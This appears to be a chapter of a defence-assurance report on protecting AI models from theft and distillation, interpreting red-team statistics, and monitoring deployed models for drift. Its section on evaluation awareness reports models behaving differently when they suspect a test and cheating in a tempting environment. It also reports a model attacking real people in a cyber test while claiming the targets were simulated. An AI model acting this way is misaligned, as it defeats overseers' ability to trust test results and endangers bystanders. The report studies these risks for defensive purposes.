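RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one below. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

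| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Access controls and logs; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Parameters only on servers; keys in a management system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder; query limits; an elite outside red team |
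| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; staged attempts to take the parameters out |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

SL3 is the first level that includes the supplier's engineers as a threat, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The drone's threat model includes an intelligence service, which points to SL4, or to SL5 if the enemy made this detector a top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

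RAND describes its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a standard, so a supplier can't hold an "SL3 certificate" from RAND. A supplier that claims SL3 should show evidence for each measure. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, guards at the data centre don't protect a second copy of the detector that an engineer keeps on a test laptop.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The feasibility scores also date from 2024, before the AI Security Institute's December 2026 network test showed how cheap some break-ins had become.

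A bigger problem for the drone is that RAND wrote the levels for frontier models, whose parameters fill terabytes. If outgoing data is limited to one megabyte a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice, but stealing a 50-megabyte detector would take only 50 seconds. The supplier of a small model therefore has to rely much more on controlling who can open the file and who holds the key.

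RAND made only minor changes in its June 2024 revision, adding acknowledgments, correcting the formatting and extending an appendix. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since developed the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They published a first draft in March on behalf of a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft starts with requirements that take years to meet, such as secure buildings and new chips, and leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

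In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the levels to know-how, such as a better way to train a model. The drone's supplier may have worked out how to train a detector to see through netting. An engineer could give that away in a short conversation, and no access log would show it.

### How to measure a copy

An extraction test measures how well an attacker can copy a model from its answers. The copy's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong. An enemy who wants its own vehicle detector cares about accuracy. Fidelity matters more to one preparing printed panels to fool the original detector, because the copy must have the same weaknesses.

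Fidelity figures can mislead. Suppose the detector finds 95% of vehicles and a copy finds 90%. If their misses are independent, they agree on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of vehicles. Two detectors built by companies that have never heard of each other could reach this figure, so a test that reports 86% fidelity may not have extracted anything. The testers need a control: a similar model trained without the target's answers. They should also check how often an attack prepared on the copy works on the original, because that is what the ministry is worried about.

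The number of queries used in an extraction test matters as much as the result, because a different number could give a different score. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which proposes a way to protect sensitive inputs, tested extraction with a fixed budget of 500 queries. It measured fidelity with R², which is 1 when the copy's outputs match the original's exactly. The paper also notes that confidence scores give a copier more information per query than bare labels do. Showing only "tank" instead of "tank, 87%" therefore means a copier needs more queries, but copying is still possible and the operator loses useful information.

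Explanations involve a similar trade-off. A heat map of the pixels that led to the label "tank" may help the operator, but it can also help an attacker copy the model with fewer queries. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, recommends that researchers plot the copy's fidelity against the number of queries. It also recommends that they state whether they count requests or runs of the model, since one explanation may require many runs. The review does not rank extraction methods across papers because the papers differ in too many other ways. A ministry should be equally wary of comparing different suppliers' extraction results.

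### What copying has cost in practice

People who copy language models usually want particular skills, so close agreement with the original matters less. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train an Alibaba model further. This method, called distillation, trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, and the researchers needed nothing else from o1.

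Other campaigns were far larger. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, and that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would have to be very tight to stop such a campaign. In the earlier example, collecting 100,000 answers at one a minute took 69 days, but someone with 100 accounts could do it in 17 hours at the same rate per account.

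The available defences all have drawbacks. The supplier can add small errors to the answers, look for unusual query patterns or restrict access, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it is hard to protect a model without making it less useful. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), more efficient attacks are also harder to detect, so the copying may be over before any defence starts to work.

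### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the joint advisory. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. One company, MiniMax, reportedly switched its collection to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that it directed the companies.

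Developers regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the agencies recognise distillation as legitimate and useful in research. They object to the scale, the fraudulent accounts and the breach of the providers' terms. AsiaOne reports that distillation is not illegal, and that Chinese officials defended it as standard practice in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and said that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, doubted whether the copied abilities would last.

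For a defence ministry, who can use a copied model matters more than the legal argument. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found Chinese military researchers using American models' answers to train small, specialised models that run on local computers. If a ministry plans operations with a model that is also sold to the public, an enemy may be able to open an account, practise prompt injections on the same model and distil the skills it wants. A private version, fine-tuned on classified documents and available only on a closed network, would at least keep the enemy from accessing what the ministry added.

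The agencies' advice could also cause problems for military customers. They recommend that providers watch for accounts that reach maximum usage at once, and quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. But an intelligence cell that has just received 10,000 captured documents would look much like a distiller. If the provider's software wrongly flagged the cell as one, the analysts would get worse answers without knowing it.

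Silent downgrading would conflict with American policy for national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can degrade an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract should therefore exempt the ministry's accounts from silent downgrading, and the provider will need another way to check that nobody has hijacked them. The memorandum also gives agencies 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies against "malicious distillation attacks". These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises.

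### Models on captured equipment

A supplier can encrypt the parameters on the drone, but the drone has to decrypt them to use the detector, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret. If the key is in ordinary memory next to the file, whoever recovers the drone gets both. A security chip can hold the key and release it only to approved software, or ground crew can load the key before each flight into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. With the second method, a wreck would contain only the encrypted file, but a drone that landed intact with charge in its battery would still have the key. A brief loss of power in flight would also erase the key and disable the detector.

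Each drone should have its own key. Otherwise an enemy who extracts the key from one drone could read every update the supplier later sends to the fleet.

The parameters are also exposed while the detector is running, because the processor has to work on the decrypted values. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the decrypted values in a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts strongly supported the method for data centres, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial AI chips still had gaps, and that the chip makers' threat models excluded physical attacks. An enemy who captures a drone can spend months physically attacking its chip. The chip's timing, as well as its electromagnetic signals, can reveal something about the model, according to research that Zhao and colleagues cite.

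In tamper response, sensors detect an attempt to open the case and the device erases its key. The device has to distinguish an enemy opening the case from a rough landing. If it wrongly erased the key once in 500 flights, a unit flying 50 times a day would lose the use of a detector every ten days on average, each time until someone reloaded the key. The supplier should report this false alarm rate along with the protection.

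Published guidance covers captured equipment poorly. RAND's levels and the SL5 draft assume a data centre with locked doors, guards and a network to monitor, and a captured drone has none of these. Suppliers have good reason to keep their tamper protection secret, so the ministry will probably have to see the evidence in confidence. The most useful evidence would be a report from an independent laboratory that received several working drones and tried to recover the model. The report should give the laboratory's time, budget and equipment, because a commander can use a finding such as "not recovered in 60 days by four specialists" but learns almost nothing from a claim of "military-grade encryption".

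The supplier can also reduce what an attacker could steal by storing nothing on the drone that it does not need, such as the training images, the labels for vehicles it will never look for, or last year's versions of the detector.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

If a suspicious model turns up later, the supplier may want to show that it was copied from the detector. When the file is an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough. Watermarks and fingerprints are for copies that someone has altered or retrained.

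To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. A fingerprint uses peculiarities the model already has, so the owner does not need to change it. Suppose the secret set has 20 images, each with one of the drone's three labels. A model that guessed at random would match all 20 with probability

(1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion.

Real detectors do not guess at random, and two built on the same base model may share its peculiarities. The owner therefore has to try the secret set on unrelated detectors too, and report how often they match. A strong match is good evidence that one model derives from the other, but it does not show who took the model, when or how.

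Neither method prevents theft or stops a thief from using the model. The owner also has to run the secret inputs through the suspect model, which is difficult when the model is inside an enemy's air defence system. Further training may weaken the mark, and a copy trained on the model's answers may never pick it up. A company can use a match as evidence in court, but an enemy in wartime has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

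Watermarks are more useful for tracing leaks. If the supplier gives each host, test centre and ally a differently watermarked copy, the watermark in a model recovered from a captured enemy drone may show which copy leaked. But such a watermark is in effect a backdoor, so the supplier should tell the ministry about it. Otherwise a scan for backdoors may raise an alarm, or a thief may discover the watermark and use it against the fleet.

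### What a reviewer can ask for

WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice for American water utilities, suggests that buyers ask AI vendors how they detect and respond to account abuse and data extraction. A defence ministry can ask vendors for much more.

| Evidence | What it should include | Warning sign |
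|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Every person and program that opened the parameters, and every copy, including backups | Shared accounts, or staff who can edit their own logs |
| Key management | Who holds each key and how quickly the supplier can replace it | One key for the whole fleet |
| Penetration test report | Attempts to take the parameters out, some starting with an employee's access; repairs and retests | A scope that leaves out the hosting company |
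| Query limits | Limits and alerts that work across linked accounts | A limit on each account only |
| Authorised extraction test | Model version, visible outputs, number of queries, accuracy, fidelity and a control | A single fidelity figure |
| Hardware test | Time, budget and number of drones | Only the chip maker's data sheet |
| Plan for a loss | Who declares the model compromised, and what the unit uses next | A plan that starts only when someone proves a theft |

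The last row matters because a theft may leave no trace. RAND's study excluded planning for the aftermath of a theft. The White House's definition of AI incident response includes preparation and recovery as well as detection. The 72-hour reporting limit in the Banks-Gillibrand bill would start only when the supplier discovered the theft. For the drone, the ministry could set a simpler rule that if an aircraft goes missing over enemy territory, everyone treats its model as stolen until the aircraft comes back.

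From then on, commanders should plan with the white-box figure and also look for vehicles by other means. The supplier also needs a replacement model. Retraining the old detector on the same images may not help much, because attacks that fool one model often fool similar ones. A better replacement would be a spare detector that the supplier had already built from a different base model and never put on an aircraft. Before anyone relies on the spare, the red team should test it against the panels it designed to fool the lost version. The ministry can rehearse the switch by declaring, without warning, that one drone is lost and timing how long the unit takes to get the spare running on the others.

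## How much a red-team result proves

A red team flies a drone 60 times past a column of five tanks with printed panels on their roofs, and the drone reports the column every time. The supplier can truthfully write "no successful attack" in its bid. But the ministry needs to know how often the attack might work in the field, and 60 passes give only a rough estimate.

### What 60 clean passes rule out

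Let p be the true probability that the attack hides the column on one pass. If the passes are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers reject any value of p that would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore the value for which

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean passes gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the miss rate. In the earlier example, the supplier claimed that the column would get through unreported on no more than one pass in 20, or 5%. Sixty clean passes are just enough to support that claim. To bring the limit below 1%, the team needs about 300 clean passes. At six passes a day, that takes 50 days of flying instead of ten.

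The ministry should fix the number of passes in advance, because a supplier that can keep flying until the figures look good has extra chances to meet the limit by luck. One successful attack in 60 passes raises the upper limit on the attack's success rate to about 7.7%. The supplier would then need 93 passes in total, with no further successful attack, to bring the limit back to 5%.

A strict test also rejects some good products. If the attack's true success rate is 1%, a detector has a 45% chance of failing a test that allows no successes in 60 passes. A test that allows two successes in 124 passes gives the ministry the same confidence about the 5% limit, but the same detector would fail it only 13% of the time.

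If the attack succeeds on six of the 60 passes, the best single estimate of its success rate is 10%, and the standard 95% interval runs from about 3.8% to 20.5%. This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the 4.9% limit for no successes in 60 puts the whole 5% at one end. Allowing only 2.5% at that end would raise the limit to 6.0%, so a report should specify which method it uses.

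Intervals this wide make it hard to rank products. If the attack beat a rival's detector on three passes out of 60, the rival's interval would be about 1% to 14%. The two intervals would overlap so much that luck could easily explain the difference.

### Passes that resemble each other

The calculation assumes that each pass is an independent trial. A real team would probably visit a few sites and fly several passes at each, with the same background, much the same light and the same printed panels. If the panels fail on the first pass at a site, they will probably fail on the later passes there too.

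Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of passes by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of passes per site and ρ measures how alike the results at one site are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table applies this to 60 clean passes at six sites, with ten passes at each.

| Similarity within a site (ρ) | Equivalent independent passes | Upper limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
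| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The team cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because every pass had the same outcome. It has to take a value from earlier trials or assume one. Flying one pass at each of sixty sites would avoid most of the problem, though moving the tanks would cost more than flying again at the same site.

Repeated passes at one site measure repeatability, which the European Defence Agency defines in its annex as the precision of measurements that the same operator makes at the same location, with the same equipment, within a short time. High repeatability is useful, but a commander can't use it to predict how the drone will perform at another site.

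Successes can cluster too. If all six successes came from one site, the attack worked on six of the ten passes there and on none of the 50 elsewhere, so the overall rate of 10% is wrong for both. An enemy who learned what was special about that site, such as a low sun behind the column, would wait for the same conditions.

An average over several attacks can hide one that works. A team might test 20 panel designs on three passes each and find that one works every time and the other 19 never do. That is three successes in 60, or 5%, but an enemy who found the successful design would use only that one. The report should therefore give a result for each design. Three passes are too few for that, because a design that fails three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. It is better to use a few passes per design to pick the most promising one, then test that one on 60 new passes.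 The new passes are needed because the best of 20 designs probably had some luck in the first round.

The 4.9% limit applies only to the panels tested, in conditions like those of the test, and against this version of the detector. More passes with the same panels would not give a limit for a design that nobody tried.

### The case against red-teaming as proof

A successful red-team attack proves that a system has a weakness, but even many failed attacks don't rule out that a better one would work. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, explain in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* why this problem is worse for AI than for most software. Tiny changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and nobody can test every condition.

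In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined recent red-teaming by AI companies and surveyed the research. They found it unclear what the term means and what part the practice can play in regulation. They accept that "red-teaming" is useful as a broad label for many ways of reducing harm, and that companies may do it well in private. But they argue that presenting red-teaming, as publicly defined, as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

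Some people who do red-teaming share these doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience with its own products, acknowledges many open questions about how to run an exercise and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming only a small part of the set of tools developers should use.

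A red-team exercise can even leave a buyer worse informed than before. Kapusta and colleagues describe a system that passes both a penetration test and a mechanical safety review, although neither included an adversarial patch that could make a robot move dangerously. A ministry with two favourable reports may well stop looking for weaknesses.

The objection is correct about proof. It rules out the claim that a system has no weaknesses, but a ministry can still learn something from a failed attack, and how much it learns depends on the team. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector has a weakness an enemy could exploit. If a team finds such weaknesses 80% of the time and finds none here, the chance falls to

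(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

With a team that finds them only 10% of the time, it falls to 47%, a drop that hardly justifies the cost of the test. Both teams would report "no successful attack".

### How to make a clean result worth more

The ministry needs evidence of how good the red team is. It can ask the team to attack a detector with known weaknesses under the same conditions. Suppose the team uses printed panels to hide a column from a detector on an aircraft. If the panels hide the column from the weak detector on 30 of 60 passes and from the supplier's on none, the panels work and the supplier's detector resists them. If they fail against both, the team may have printed them badly or flown in the wrong light, and the supplier's clean result is weak evidence that its detector withstands attack.

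The report should also give the team's effort and access. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* does this for language models. The institute's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The government calls this roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable, so a report that gave only "broken" or "not broken" would not have shown the progress. Several hours would still be too short for a defence buyer, since an enemy can spend months on an attack.

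METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a good example of such disclosure in its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). The tests concerned the model's ability to do AI research, not its resistance to attack, but a red team could make the same kind of statement. METR says it worked under an unpaid agreement, with access through Anthropic's interface and some information from the company. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. METR also dates its observations to 23 September, seven weeks before publication, and identifies the model snapshot it tested. These details let a reader judge what METR could have missed and how much influence Anthropic had.

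A second exercise by a different team helps in two ways. The new team may find something the first one missed, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds ten and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different weaknesses between them, so the estimate is that about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that every weakness was equally easy to find. Neither is quite true, and both teams will tend to miss the weaknesses that are hardest to find, so more than four probably remain.

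The red team should also design its attacks for the defences it faces. A formal guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, but only up to a certain size, and for the drone that limit is far too small to cover a panel. The passes therefore remain the main evidence.

### Changes that make a result out of date

A system's resistance to attack can change without anyone intending it. Kapusta and colleagues want testers to repeat their checks periodically and after particular events, and they treat any declaration of assurance as dependent on those repeated checks.

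| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any of the detector's answers, including its answers to old attacks | The recorded attacks, then new ones designed for the new version |
| New sensor | How many pixels a panel fills, and which attacks reach the model at all | Field passes with the new sensor |
| Changed prompt | How a language model treats planted instructions, even with the same parameters | Prompt injection tests on the complete system |
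| Supplier's update to a hosted model | Potentially everything, perhaps without notice | The whole set of tests, once the supplier has identified the version |

A prompt change is easy to overlook. An officer who adds "follow any formatting instructions in the document" to a summarising model's standing instructions may make planted instructions more effective. The model file would still match its recorded hash, so the ministry needs to keep the prompt under version control as well.

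Kapusta and colleagues list sensor degradation and shifts in the input data among the causes of drift. A scratched lens or a new season could therefore alter the drone's resistance to panels even if nobody has changed the software.

Testers cannot simply add together passes from before and after a change, because they come from two different systems. Ten clean passes after an update put an upper limit of 26% on the attack's success rate. If the update had raised that rate to 50%, the attack would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten passes. At 10%, all ten passes would still be clean 35% of the time. The ministry could accept a short retest for a small change, but the supplier should stop quoting 4.9% until someone has flown the full set again.

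### Language models that suspect a test

A large language model, unlike a vehicle detector, can pick up signs that a scenario is staged, reason about who might be watching and behave differently as a result. This makes its pre-deployment tests harder to interpret.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) what it found when it tested new models before their release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the firm Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

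A model may consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The online writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

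In November 2026, the researcher peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task after almost never cheating in most of peralice's purpose-built tests, which suggests that the low rates in those tests would not carry over to real work.

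*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Announcing that a test was under way made no significant difference, but stating its purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may explain peralice's result, since that one line both announced a test and hinted at what it measured. The error can go either way, so a ministry cannot just mark every test score down by a fixed amount.

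The model that summarises captured documents may recognise a planted instruction as a test and ignore it, then obey a similar one in service. The ministry can make tests harder to recognise by mixing test documents into a queue of ordinary ones. It can also run the same documents three times, with no announcement, with a line announcing a test, and with a line that gives the test's purpose. A large difference between the runs is a reason to distrust the score. A small difference gives only limited reassurance, because the model may suspect a test even without an announcement. If it does so in 96% of runs, the unannounced run is a poor stand-in for real use.

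Suppliers may use the same uncertainty to explain away a bad result, by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it knew nobody could get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which that argument failed. During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replays of the test, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the document model obeys a planted order in a trial, the ministry should record a successful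 attack, whatever the model wrote about being in a test.

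## Monitoring behaviour in service

A red team tests one version of the detector for a few weeks, but the drone may then fly for years over places the team never visited. JSP 936 therefore requires checks that the drone stays inside its ODD and that the detector still performs acceptably. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that, for security, a system may need to be "self-defending and self-monitoring, with minimal manual interference", but it doesn't say how to achieve this.

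Monitoring is harder than testing because nobody knows the correct answers while the system is in service. In a trial, the red team knows where the tanks are and can count how many the system misses. Over enemy territory, monitoring software can only check for indirect signs that something is wrong.

### What software can check

Kapusta and colleagues recommend tracking the model's performance, its operating environment, drift in its data, the system's health and signs of mishaps. The table applies this advice to the drone and to the language model that summarises captured documents.

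| Check | Example | What an alarm may mean | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Altitude, light, position | The drone has left its ODD | A printed panel inside the ODD |
| Unfamiliar inputs | An image unlike the training images | Snow, a new vehicle, a faulty camera or an altered object | A hostile input that resembles the training images |
| Disagreement | The thermal camera shows a hot engine where the detector finds no vehicle | A fault in one sensor, or an attack on it | A problem that affects both sensors |
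| Drift in outputs | The share of vehicles labelled as lorries doubles in a week | The detector has got worse, or the enemy has moved lorries in | A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet |
| Query patterns | Linked accounts send thousands of queries | Someone is copying the model | Queries to a captured drone |
| Tool actions | The document model tries to send an email | A document contains a planted instruction | A false summary, which needs no unusual action |

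The check on operating conditions is the most dependable, because an altimeter and a light meter involve no machine learning. It still needs a margin, so if the altimeter can be wrong by 10 metres, the warning should come at 390 metres instead of 400. Some limits are harder to measure. No instrument on the drone detects "farmland without snow", so either the ground crew has to enter a weather report or the software has to classify the terrain from the image.

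Disagreement between two detectors is useful only once the supplier has measured how often they disagree in normal use. The detectors in the earlier copying example agree on 86% of vehicles, so they disagree on 14% even without an attack. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but a rise from 14% to 30% over one valley is worth investigating.

The software that runs a language model with tools can record every action the model requests, including the tool, the file and the recipient. It can then allow only actions on a short list and block the rest or refer them to a person. The Australian controls that IDM describes include fine-grained permissions of this sort. The model's written reasoning is less dependable than its actions, since the model may write it differently when there are signs that evaluators are reading. If a planted instruction only makes the model leave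 a brigade out of a summary, the record of actions will look normal, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the original documents.

### Detecting an unfamiliar input

One common method measures how far a new image lies from the training images. It uses the image's features, which are the numbers that a model computes just before it gives its answer. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the standard version, called the Mahalanobis distance:

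1. Run the training images through the model and record the features φ(x) of each image x.
2. For each class c, such as tank or lorry, calculate the average features μ_c. For all classes together, calculate a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image, calculate its distance from each class, d_c = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c), and keep the smallest.
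4. Flag the image if this smallest distance is above a threshold T.

Suppose the model had only two features, and they were unrelated. Among tanks, the first averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. A new image has features 8 and 24, so its distance from the tanks is (3/1)² + (4/4)², or 10. If 95% of familiar images score below 6, the supplier could set T at 6. The software would then flag this image, provided its distance from every other class is also above 6.

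The method was designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. The drone's supplier could apply it to the contents of each box the detector draws, but it would then never check a tank that the detector missed, so the software should also score the whole frame.

Müller and Hein set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With one model, 58.2% of unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 31.3% for a similar model that was slightly less accurate at its main task. They trace the difference to the size of the features, which varied far more in the first model than the method assumes. Images with small features, including plain black ones, tended to pass whether they were familiar or not. Scaling every image's features to the same length improved the results consistently across 44 models, and with the best model 18.4% of unfamiliar images then passed. A supplier therefore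 can't rely on a published figure for its monitor. It has to test the monitor on the detector it is selling, and again after retraining.

Detection also depends on what the unfamiliar object looks like. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. Most did worse when the unfamiliar object looked unlike the thing the model was trained to examine. On a skin lesion classifier, for example, they were better at flagging images with red ink marks, which resemble lesions, than images with black or green ones. Methods based on features, like the one above, lost an average of 0.07 in ROC-AUC, the score used in the TrojAI tests. Methods based on the model's confidence lost only 0.015, but many of them already scored poorly. Purple ink also cut the classifier's own accuracy by 20 percentage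 points.

Small changes across a whole image are even harder to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that most methods scored between 0.54 and 0.59, close to guessing, on photographs only slightly different from the training set. On larger changes they reached about 0.75.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better tuning won't solve this, because the usual methods measure something other than unfamiliarity. Methods based on a model's uncertainty can get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the model receives more data of the familiar kind. The paper also points out that many users would prefer a model that copes with a mild change to one that raises an alarm about it. The drone's operators, for example, want the detector to keep finding tanks when the leaves turn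 brown, and an alarm would only distract them.

All these results concern ordinary unfamiliar images, so they are weak evidence about images an enemy has designed. A ministry should accept such a monitor as a way to detect snow or a broken camera. A supplier that claims the monitor also detects printed panels needs to show results with such panels.

### Detecting a gradual change

Some problems are too small to notice in any one image, such as a lens slowly getting dirty or the enemy gradually bringing in vehicles the detector has rarely seen. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control, adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to notice. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page.

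Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, applied it to medical images at the US Food and Drug Administration. To detect a rise, the software updates a running sum S each day:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ₀ − k)

Here x is the day's measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h, commonly four standard deviations. A second, mirror-image sum detects falls in the measurement.

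Suppose the drone's software averages the unfamiliarity scores of each day's images. This daily average is normally 10, with a standard deviation of 2, so k is 1 and h is 8. Then the enemy starts using a new kind of lorry.

| Day | Score | Score − 10 − 1 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 | 10 (alarm) |

A simpler rule would raise an alarm on any day whose score was more than three standard deviations from normal. That would have required a score above 16, so the rule would have raised no alarms all week.

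Zamzmi and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation with 100 scans a day. For a month, up to 1% of the scans were of the wrong type, and then the share rose to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma rule flagged only one day, about a week after the change, which a user might have dismissed as a fluke. In a harder test, which mixed children's chest X-rays with adults', CUSUM again detected the change quickly but gave several false alarms beforehand.

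Other methods for detecting drift vary widely in how often they raise false alarms and miss real changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them on a public table of personal incomes for a simulated month in which nothing changed. The population stability index, which is popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days when it had 200. Another method hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it also missed nearly every change that Singh introduced. A drift check on a drone that sends back only a few dozen images a day could raise frequent false alarms too, so the supplier should report how many images the check needs.

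Singh also writes that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms but missed changes. This is plausible, but the detailed counts in the paper's appendix are the same with and without the stricter threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risks, is better evidence. It tested CUSUM thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on 48 simulated runs. Higher thresholds led to fewer false alarms and later detection, and none of the three detected the change in every run.

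### How many alarms are real

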